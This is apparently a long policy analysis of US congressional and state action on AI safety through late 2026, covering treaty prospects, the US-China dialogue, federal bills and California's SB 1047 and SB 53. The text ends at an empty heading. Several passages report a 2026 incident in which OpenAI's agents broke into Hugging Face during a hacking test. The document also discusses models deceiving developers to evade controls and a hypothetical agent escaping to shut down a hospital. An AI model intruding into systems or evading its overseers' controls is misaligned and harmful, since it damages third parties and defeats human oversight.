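Congress has done almost nothing towards an international agreement on AI safety. No member appears to have introduced a bill to create a world AI agency or to require the president to seek a safety treaty, and the main bill on international cooperation would exclude China. Presidents Biden and Trump set the policy themselves, and it led to a limited dialogue between the United States and China in September 2026.

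### What the professors wanted to build

Bengio wanted the treaty to standardise who may use advanced AI systems, which safety restrictions and fairness requirements apply to them, and how countries defend themselves against cyberattacks. He compared the UN agency that would support the treaty to the IAEA, but the comparison is a little misleading because IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites themselves, whereas Bengio left enforcement to national regulators and trade pressure. His proposal more closely resembles civil aviation, where a UN agency sets standards, national authorities enforce them, and the United States restricts airlines from countries whose oversight falls short.

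Bengio also suggested auditing his proposed network of secure laboratories under internationally agreed safety rules. The CERN-like body Russell proposed could fund and coordinate research, spread the results and work with regulators without needing a central research facility.

Russell complained that the UN, the OECD and other organisations were already running AI processes with little coordination and no clear mandate to reach an agreement among all the major powers. Part of his case for a single American AI agency was that the United States would struggle to take part in global coordination if several agencies and committees shared responsibility for AI. Congress never created the agency, and in November 2026 it was the Treasury secretary who described the new AI talks with China.

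### What Congress can do about a treaty

The Constitution lets the president negotiate treaties but requires two thirds of the senators present to consent. A UN convention on the rights of disabled people failed in 2012 with 61 senators in favor and 38 against. The Democrats' 56 seats from January would leave them 11 votes short of two thirds if every senator voted.

The Senate has previously accepted an agency like the one Bengio wanted. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, and the Senate approved its founding treaty in June 1957 by 67 votes to 19. A president can also avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties need by asking for ordinary majorities in both chambers, as presidents do for trade deals, or by making an agreement on their own authority, though a successor can usually drop it.

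Congress has limited power to start international negotiations. The Supreme Court wrote in 1936 that the president alone negotiates with other countries, so a law ordering him to seek an AI treaty might not bind him. Congress can hold hearings, pass nonbinding resolutions, assign tasks to agencies and provide money. It can also withhold money. Since 2011, for example, it has barred NASA from spending its funds on bilateral cooperation with China without special clearance.

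### Cooperation without China

The Future of AI Innovation Act, which would also give CAISI a legal basis, has the most detailed plan for international cooperation. The Commerce Department would seek coalitions with "like-minded" governments (U.S. Congress, 2026). These coalitions would support technical standards led by the private sector, share data and expertise, and encourage international bodies to adopt American standards. Partner countries would need adequate safety standards, protection for intellectual property, and export controls.

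Under the bill, China could not join the coalition until the US Trade Representative, the official in charge of trade negotiations, found that it was keeping the promises it made when it entered the World Trade Organization in 2001. This condition has nothing to do with AI, so China could accept every safety rule Bengio wanted and still be shut out over its industrial subsidies. The bill would not stop a president from talking to Beijing separately, but a coalition without China could not agree on the worldwide rules Bengio wanted.

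The bill became more adversarial between 2024 and 2026. In *Future of AI Innovation Act Improves Responsible AI Innovation*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the coalition in the original bill as a way to promote common AI safety practices worldwide. The congressional committee's 2024 text already excluded China. The 2026 bill added a request for the coalition to argue for approaches to AI governance that "counter influence from foreign adversaries". It also added work on protecting technology from those adversaries and, more usefully for safety, on keeping AI models secure against hackers.

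The Senate Commerce Committee also removed the provision of the original bill closest to the research body Russell had proposed. The provision would have directed the National Science Foundation to support AI research with one or more partner countries. Its purpose was innovation, so safety research would have had to compete with other subjects, but American scientists would at least have had a programme to apply to.

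The committee approved the rest on 31 July 2024, according to LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). The bill later reached the Senate's calendar, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), but never got a vote. Its supporters hoped to add it to the annual defence bill but failed after Cruz and a few other Republican senators objected, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

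The 2026 version was still in committee at the end of August, according to Modern Action's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. The table of contents in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* shows that the June 2026 House draft had a section with the same heading. The idea therefore has sponsors from both parties, but the alliance would set voluntary standards.

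One international AI provision did become law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a working group with allies on military AI. The group's purpose was to help the countries' armed forces use AI together, not to keep AI under control.

### Resolutions and calls for a treaty

Public bill trackers list several measures on AI and foreign policy from 2025 and 2026, but none proposes an AI safety treaty. The closest is an October 2025 House resolution that calls for a common AI strategy in the Americas, according to Congress Docket's *H.Res. 836* (2025). The resolution is mainly about bias, social justice and democratic values. Trackers list bills by title and short summary, so a clause about negotiations in a long bill would be easy to miss.

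Other measures treat AI as a contest. A Senate resolution introduced on 6 November 2025 calls for the United States to achieve and keep "artificial intelligence dominance", according to Congress Docket's *S.Res. 490* (2025). It appears to be the resolution that Coons and the Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton introduced that day. Their resolution also backed limits on chip sales to China, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). A bill that Hawley introduced in January 2025, listed by Steptoe, sought to separate American AI development from China's and could have made joint safety research with Chinese laboratories illegal. A Senate bill from August 2026 would require a report on China's strength in AI, and AIP's *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* (2026) lists one cosponsor, a Democrat.

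The clearest call for a treaty from a member of Congress came from Sanders, in a social media post on 13 September 2026. He urged President Trump to negotiate a "comprehensive treaty" with President Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*. He compared it to the nuclear arms agreement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached in the 1980s. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July, had asked Washington to back an international effort, but the letter does not seem to have led to a bill.

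Ten days after his post, Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill also "pushes for international cooperation", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. It is unclear how strongly it does so, since neither the Associated Press account in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) nor Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* mentions a treaty among the bill's terms. The sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a top priority if they won Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, so the next Congress may show whether the party also wants international rules.

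Congress may have shown so little interest partly because its members can do almost nothing about a treaty themselves. A senator can write a licensing bill, hold hearings on it and bargain over the text, but has to wait for the president on a treaty. The professors didn't push for a treaty either, since neither of them named one when Hawley asked for their priorities.

### From Bletchley to Paris

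Russell had wanted governments to settle the outline of an agreement before a summit that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, was planning for late 2023, but they did not. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to keep talking and asked Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI safety. The declaration created no agency or binding rules.

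The Biden administration then helped build a network of national AI safety institutes, which held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Nine countries and the European Union belonged to it, but China did not. In an early exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested the same Meta model to compare their methods. The comparison was useful because governments can't agree on a safety limit if they measure the danger differently.

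Congress funded the American institute but appears never to have passed anything about the network itself. The network's members dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

Biden also signed a binding AI treaty in September 2024, drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The treaty deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and largely lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies. Neither president appears to have asked the Senate to approve it.

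In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, the Trump administration refused to sign a declaration that about 60 countries, including China, supported. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. But the refusal is limited evidence that the administration would oppose a safety treaty, because the declaration included little about catastrophic risk. Britain also refused to sign, partly because its government thought the text did too little on national security.

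### The dialogue with China

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", Global News reported. The next day, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on global safety rules, according to Scripps News. Two days after that, following Trump's summit with Xi, his administration announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. (Trump had decided that "super intelligence" should replace "artificial intelligence" in government documents, so the name doesn't mean that the talks are only about machines more capable than humans.)

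The White House said the US-China AI dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026)). On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries also expected to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He described the dialogue as already established, but it isn't clear whether the November meeting took place.

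The incident channel is modest but could be valuable. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick warning could keep Chinese officials from mistaking the shutdown for a deliberate attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said that both governments would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

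Congress could help with the first of those steps. Federal law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents, so the government may not know about an incident that it should warn China about. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting rule would largely fix this, and its sponsors would not have to mention China.

### Would China cheat?

The usual objection to a treaty is that the United States would obey it and China would not. Common Dreams reported that Amodei, who supports slowing down in some respects, told CBS News the hardest question was what to do if China didn't honour a slowdown. Chang Jun Yan, who teaches military studies in Singapore, thought a deal would be "next to impossible" because both countries treat AI as a core security interest. The two governments agreed to a dialogue within two weeks, which was more than many people expected, but the dialogue doesn't require either side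 to slow down.

Russell answered that every state wants AI to stay under human control. That is true, but it may not be enough to make states keep an agreement. Suppose two countries sign an agreement that is worth 100 to each of them if both keep it. A country that secretly breaks it gets 150 if it keeps control of the system it builds, and nothing if it loses control. If its leaders put the chance of losing control at 10%, breaking the agreement is worth 135 on average, so they break it. They would keep it out of self-interest only if they thought the chance was above one in three.

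Now suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching a cheating country before it finishes the system, and sanctions would leave it with only 50 if caught. Cheating is then worth 92.5, so even leaders who think the danger is small do better by complying. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why shared interest and verification work better together than either does alone.

Verification has had mixed results. Russell's example, the agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, survived a serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. Scientists could detect the violation because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, whereas training an AI model leaves no such trace. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear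 sites that Iraq had declared but missed a secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

AI is probably somewhere between the two. The largest training runs need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, which are hard to hide from satellites. It is much harder to find out what the chips inside are doing without exposing a company's secrets, and better algorithms will let a cheater use fewer chips. The location checks in the Chip Security Act could become part of a verification system, though Congress designed them to keep chips out of China, not to reassure it.

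Congress could pay for research on verification now, without waiting for a president to negotiate. In 1959, the United States similarly started a large research programme on detecting nuclear tests, four years before it signed a treaty that banned them in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

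## Why did Congress turn to innovation first in 2025?

Republican leaders made innovation the priority in Congress after they won the 2024 elections, and President Trump's opposition to new rules has kept it the priority. But Congress as a whole shifted less than its leaders did. It never passed the main measures on the new agenda, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the boldest one, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

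### The new majority

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which required his staff to write a national plan.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz took over the Commerce Committee, which handles many of the AI bills. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican known for her work on children's online safety and musicians' rights, took over Blumenthal's subcommittee. Nobody had to vote down the 2023 proposals, because the bills had lapsed, Romney had retired, and the new chairs could leave any successor bills off the calendar. The reporting duty for large training runs, which had rested on Biden's executive order, was the only proposal that lost legal force.

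### "Winning the AI Race"

Cruz set out the new priorities on 8 May 2025 at a Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". His four witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Brad Smith of Microsoft, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. They talked mostly about electricity, chips, building permits and exports.

Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and Smith had praised the Blumenthal–Hawley framework that September. At the 2025 hearing, Altman said that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous". No licensing bill was pending, but his testimony showed that licensing had lost its best-known supporter in the industry. Cruz also announced that he would write a bill to let AI companies test products with fewer rules.

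### The moratorium on state laws

Within a week, House Republicans added a moratorium to their large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that specifically regulated AI models or automated decisions. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known about the moratorium when she voted for the bill.

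The moratorium would have blocked state laws without setting federal safety rules in their place. It would have prevented states from enacting the professors' proposals while Congress was not enacting them either.

Republicans were using a budget procedure called reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. A state that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Blackburn, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions, then abandoned it a day later. Early on 1 July the Senate approved her amendment to remove the moratorium.

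Opposition to the ban was weaker than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the ban. Still, 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and children's safety groups had objected to it, and few senators wanted to defend it in public.

### The Action Plan, the SANDBOX Act and the December order

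The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, the plan put innovation and the removal of barriers ahead of guardrails, and proposed faster permits for data centres and looser clean air and water rules. It did not include licensing, red lines or recall powers.

The plan kept parts of the professors' list that put little burden on companies. It recommended federal research on how trained models work internally and how to control them, similar to the research Russell wanted the government to fund. It also called for CAISI to test leading models for national security risks with the developers' cooperation, and for officials to explore location checks on exported chips. But the plan only made recommendations to federal agencies and provided no new money, so Congress still had to fund the research.

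On 10 September Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, the bill he had announced in May. A company could ask federal agencies to waive or change rules that hindered an AI product, for two years at a time and up to ten years in total. It would have to describe the risks and how it planned to limit them. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House's science office. Russell had proposed nearly the reverse, a licence that a company would need before it could sell its system. There is no known committee vote on Cruz's bill.

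In late November, House leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but gave up after members of both parties objected. Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain leftover broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. Alan Butler, who runs the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order could not repeal laws that states had passed, though it could make states hesitate before copying the professors' proposals.

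### Who still testified about safety

Neither Russell nor Bengio appears to have testified to Congress in 2025. Academics still testified about safety, but mostly about how chatbots affect their users. On 16 September Hawley held a hearing at which parents described how chatbots had harmed their children, including two teenagers who killed themselves. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina and the American Psychological Association, asked for safeguards for minors, a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed therapists, and money for independent research.

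Two more academic witnesses spoke at a House hearing on chatbots on 18 November. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, wanted limits on what companies do with people's conversations. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, was concerned about the lack of good evidence on how chatbots affect mental health.

Members of Congress still heard warnings about loss of control in 2025, at a June hearing of the House committee on competition with China. The warnings came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, rather than from independent academics.

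### The developers ask for rules

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and a run of similar incidents drew attention back to the professors' original worry. Congress was slow to respond. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, noted on 4 September that the Senate would be away until the 14th.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. WLRN reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with him. Two days later Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy.

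Republican leaders in Congress were more polite but no more willing to act. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, didn't expect any proposal to reach a vote in the time left. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had barely discussed the subject at its weekly policy lunch.

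Hawley and Blumenthal asked the leaders for a vote on their testing bill, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but they didn't get one. Hawley also distrusted the developers' change of position. MeriTalk reported that he criticised executives for backing measures that he said would exempt AI companies from competition law and let them help write their own rules.

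### Hinton's briefing

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and won a Nobel Prize in 2024, spoke to members of Congress on 16 September at a meeting Sanders had organised. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), the other listed speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

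Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place. He called the break-in a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI had begun to design better AI, which would get out of control unless people slowed it down. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) relayed these remarks from NBC News. His warning was much more urgent than Bengio's in 2023, when Bengio thought human-level AI might still be two decades away.

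The setting was weaker, though, because this was a briefing. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) pointed out that there was no transcript or sworn testimony, so the public knows only what participants told reporters. Sanders invited both parties to the briefing, but SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) reported that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came. In July 2023, the professors had spoken on the record to a subcommittee whose leaders from both parties were working on a bill together.

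Kennedy said Congress should take even a 1% chance of disaster seriously, but he didn't think it was ready to attempt a global solution. He had asked the Senate to pass his own kill switch bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

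The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check their controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported that they also promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. This promise is very close to Russell's red line on intrusion, but it lacks the penalty he attached. The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, so each company can choose an evaluator and a standard that suit it.

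OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had also signed the White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023. The 2026 accord is more specific about who inside a company is responsible, but it is still voluntary, even though models had become much more capable in the intervening three years and there had been several break-ins. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken promise as deception, but only after the damage was done.

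The text does mention future "laws or regulations". Basu reported that Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

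AI mattered more in the 2026 midterms than in any earlier election. Crowell & Moring reported that in one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that much of the anger was about data centres. Voters who object to data centres because of their electricity bills have not asked Congress for a licensing agency, and legislation on electricity costs would satisfy them.

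Two networks of political groups fought over AI rules. Public First, which Amodei helped fund, spent more than $63 million promoting stricter regulation, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others, spent at least $54 million promoting light regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races undecided.

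Leading the Future backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, so neither record is much evidence of what the money achieved, even though the second looks better. The Manhattan primary in which the two sides opposed each other is better evidence. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

The pro-industry network did less well later, spending more than $4.1 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that both networks had by then largely withdrawn from direct support for candidates in general elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributed the industry groups' change of tactics to a backlash among voters of both parties.

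### Which explanation fits the dates?

A change in party control is the explanation that fits the evidence best. The reporting duty ended on the day the presidency changed hands, and the hearings changed within four months. But Hawley, a Republican, introduced the strictest bipartisan testing bill of 2025, and a Republican-led Senate rejected the moratorium. An earlier Democratic-led Senate had also failed to pass any of the 2023 proposals.

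The limits of party control help explain these exceptions. Control gave Republican leaders a reliable way to stop safety bills, but it didn't give them the votes to pass their own agenda. Hawley could introduce his bill without anyone's permission, but Cruz's committee didn't have to act on it. To pass the moratorium, the leaders needed nearly all Republican senators, many of whom came from states with their own AI laws.

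Campaign money explains less of the turn to innovation than its size suggests. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), Leading the Future launched in August 2025. The May hearing, the moratorium's defeat and the Action Plan all came earlier, so the group cannot have caused them. Its money may later have discouraged members from introducing safety bills, but they introduced far more of them in 2026, when the group was spending, than in 2025.

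Ordinary lobbying and earlier donations fit the timing better. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz backed Trump in the 2024 campaign. Lobbying can help explain why leaders listened to the industry, but not why the moratorium was defeated, since several of the largest technology companies wanted it to pass.

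Rivalry with China gave leaders an argument for putting innovation first. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Leaders could then say that any new rule would help China. But fear of China also led to the export bills, which are strict regulation, and the moratorium failed even though its supporters had made the same argument. The administration didn't follow the argument consistently either. Three days after announcing the H200 sales to China, Trump signed the order against state AI laws, which he justified partly as a way to win the AI race.

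The companies began changing their position before the election. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to override state AI laws. When the country's best-known AI company stopped asking for a licensing agency, senators who wanted one lost a useful ally. But the industry was never united, and Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium. Events in 2026 are stronger evidence that the companies' wishes did not decide the matter. That September they appealed to the White House for binding rules, but Trump refused and they got a voluntary accord. Their earlier support for deregulation may have contributed to the turn towards innovation, but withdrawing that support did not reverse it.

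The lack of a visible accident cannot explain a change between 2023 and 2025, because there had been no such accident in 2023 either. But it helps explain why, under the same Republican majority, Hawley's chatbot bill, which grieving parents supported, got through committee and his testing bill did not.

The Hugging Face break-in was an accident of sorts, and new bills followed quickly, but none became law. Solender observed that bipartisan lawmaking now tends to follow crises, citing the large bipartisan laws passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Those examples make the theory look a little stronger than it is, because those crises killed people or threatened members of Congress, and the president at the time wanted the laws. The break-in killed nobody, and the current president called the danger a hoax.

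The simplest explanation that fits all the evidence is that a new president and new committee chairs stopped the safety bills. Concern about China and the industry's change of position made that easier to defend, and the absence of victims kept the political risk low. The bills could be stopped without most members rejecting the professors' ideas, and there is little sign that most members did.

### Has the turn ended?

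In early December 2026, the law still reflected the innovation-first policy. On 2 December, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Lieu had hoped to pass his kill switch bill in the session after the election, but the limits on chip exports were the AI measures closest to passage.

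Republican leaders will lose control of the agenda in January. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*. That is close to the testing regime Amodei proposed in July 2023, with a mandatory audit. In the House, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran have started an AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members, Lau and colleagues reported.

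Democrats can also get information without passing a law. Their committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can decline for now, but from January the same members will be able to issue subpoenas. WilmerHale expects them to examine CAISI as well (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). The administration has renamed the centre a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

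A statute is much harder, because Democrats alone cannot end debate in the Senate and Trump can veto any bill that passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a chance for light-touch rules that address the main concerns. Safety advocates could reasonably fear that a law weak enough for Trump to sign would make a stronger one harder to pass later. They may do better to attach a few narrow duties, such as incident reporting, to a spending or defence bill that he needs.

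Trump's position may also be less fixed than it appears from his posts. His administration switched off two of Anthropic's models in June, and Hawley told Roll Call that it was already doing some testing of advanced models informally. The administration has used government power over AI companies when it wanted to, but has refused to let Congress set rules for when and how it does so. Trump might eventually accept a law that lets him test and suspend models, since his administration already does both, but he would lose the freedom to act without explaining himself to a judge.

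## Which proposals did the states enact instead?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for the largest AI developers, which mostly require companies to disclose how they handle dangers. None of the laws requires a licence, forbids a particular model behaviour or expressly allows an official to recall a model. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Members of Congress have since copied much of the states' wording into federal bills that would override the state laws.

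### California's first attempt

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft of the model's weights, and "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", as quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so companies that publish their weights would not have had to shut down copies outside their control.

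The developer would also have had to test the model, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who wanted enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

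Michigan Public (2024) described the bill as making companies liable for the harm their models cause, but the state would also have had to show that a company had violated one of the bill's duties. The attorney general could then have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $500 million, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $50 million.

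Russell and Bengio supported the bill, although it lacked the licensing they had asked Congress for in 2023. In August 2024 they signed a letter with Geoffrey Hinton and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig that called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The letter pointed out that the bill had no licensing regime and let companies assess their own risks.

Other well-known academics opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford University computer scientist, argued that developers would stop publishing models if they were held responsible for what others did with them, and that university researchers would then lose tools they depend on. Andrew Ng wanted the law to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the general technology. Yann LeCun of New York University, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, also opposed it.

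Bengio had told the Senate that many academics have no commercial ties, but Li had co-founded an AI start-up, Ng ran an AI investment fund and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. Those ties don't make their arguments wrong. Li's was the strongest, because even with the narrow shutdown duty, a developer would have had to consider, before publishing a model, what other people might do with it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone used a model in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that the state might be right to act alone if Congress did nothing.

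His first objection is a better argument for covering more models than for covering none. The second is close to Ng's, but a model that could escape its developer's control is dangerous before anyone puts it to a risky use. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to adopt, publish and follow a safety policy. That slightly understates the bill's reach, since the bill would also have forbidden some releases.

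### The expert group and SB 53

Newsom asked Li to help lead a group that would advise the state on frontier models. Its other leaders were Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge. The group's final report, published in June 2025, had a "strong emphasis on transparency and reporting", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Within weeks, Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to include the report's findings. The state senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

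The main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when it releases a new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases, according to ZwillGen. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

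California's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). At its 2025 rate, OpenAI earned that much revenue in about 26 minutes. The California Assembly's analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists a kill switch and third-party audits among the proposals that the final law left out.

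Like SB 1047, SB 53 defines the models it covers by computing power, and it adds a revenue test that narrows its main duties further. If Newsom's main concern had been small but dangerous models, he should have disliked SB 53 too. He more likely signed it because its duties were lighter and because his own experts and Anthropic backed it.

California enacted a duty to report incidents instead of the recall Russell proposed, and legislators also narrowed what must be reported. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, the best-known case of the behaviour Russell wanted to forbid, so that part of the definition would not cover the attack. Another part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside an evaluation designed to bring out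 such behaviour. OpenAI was running a hacking test, so lawyers could argue about whether this exception applied, and the duty might not cover the attack at all.

The public will learn little from the reports companies file, because the law exempts them from California's public records act, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill. Starting in 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual report on incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the information, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Companies also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California can demand more than the federal government can, but outside researchers won't be able to study individual failures unless a company discloses them.

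SB 53 also revived SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) says the law creates a consortium to design a framework for the cluster. This is more precise than Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), which describes the law as establishing the cluster itself. Even the consortium depends on the legislature providing the money.

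### New York, Illinois and Utah

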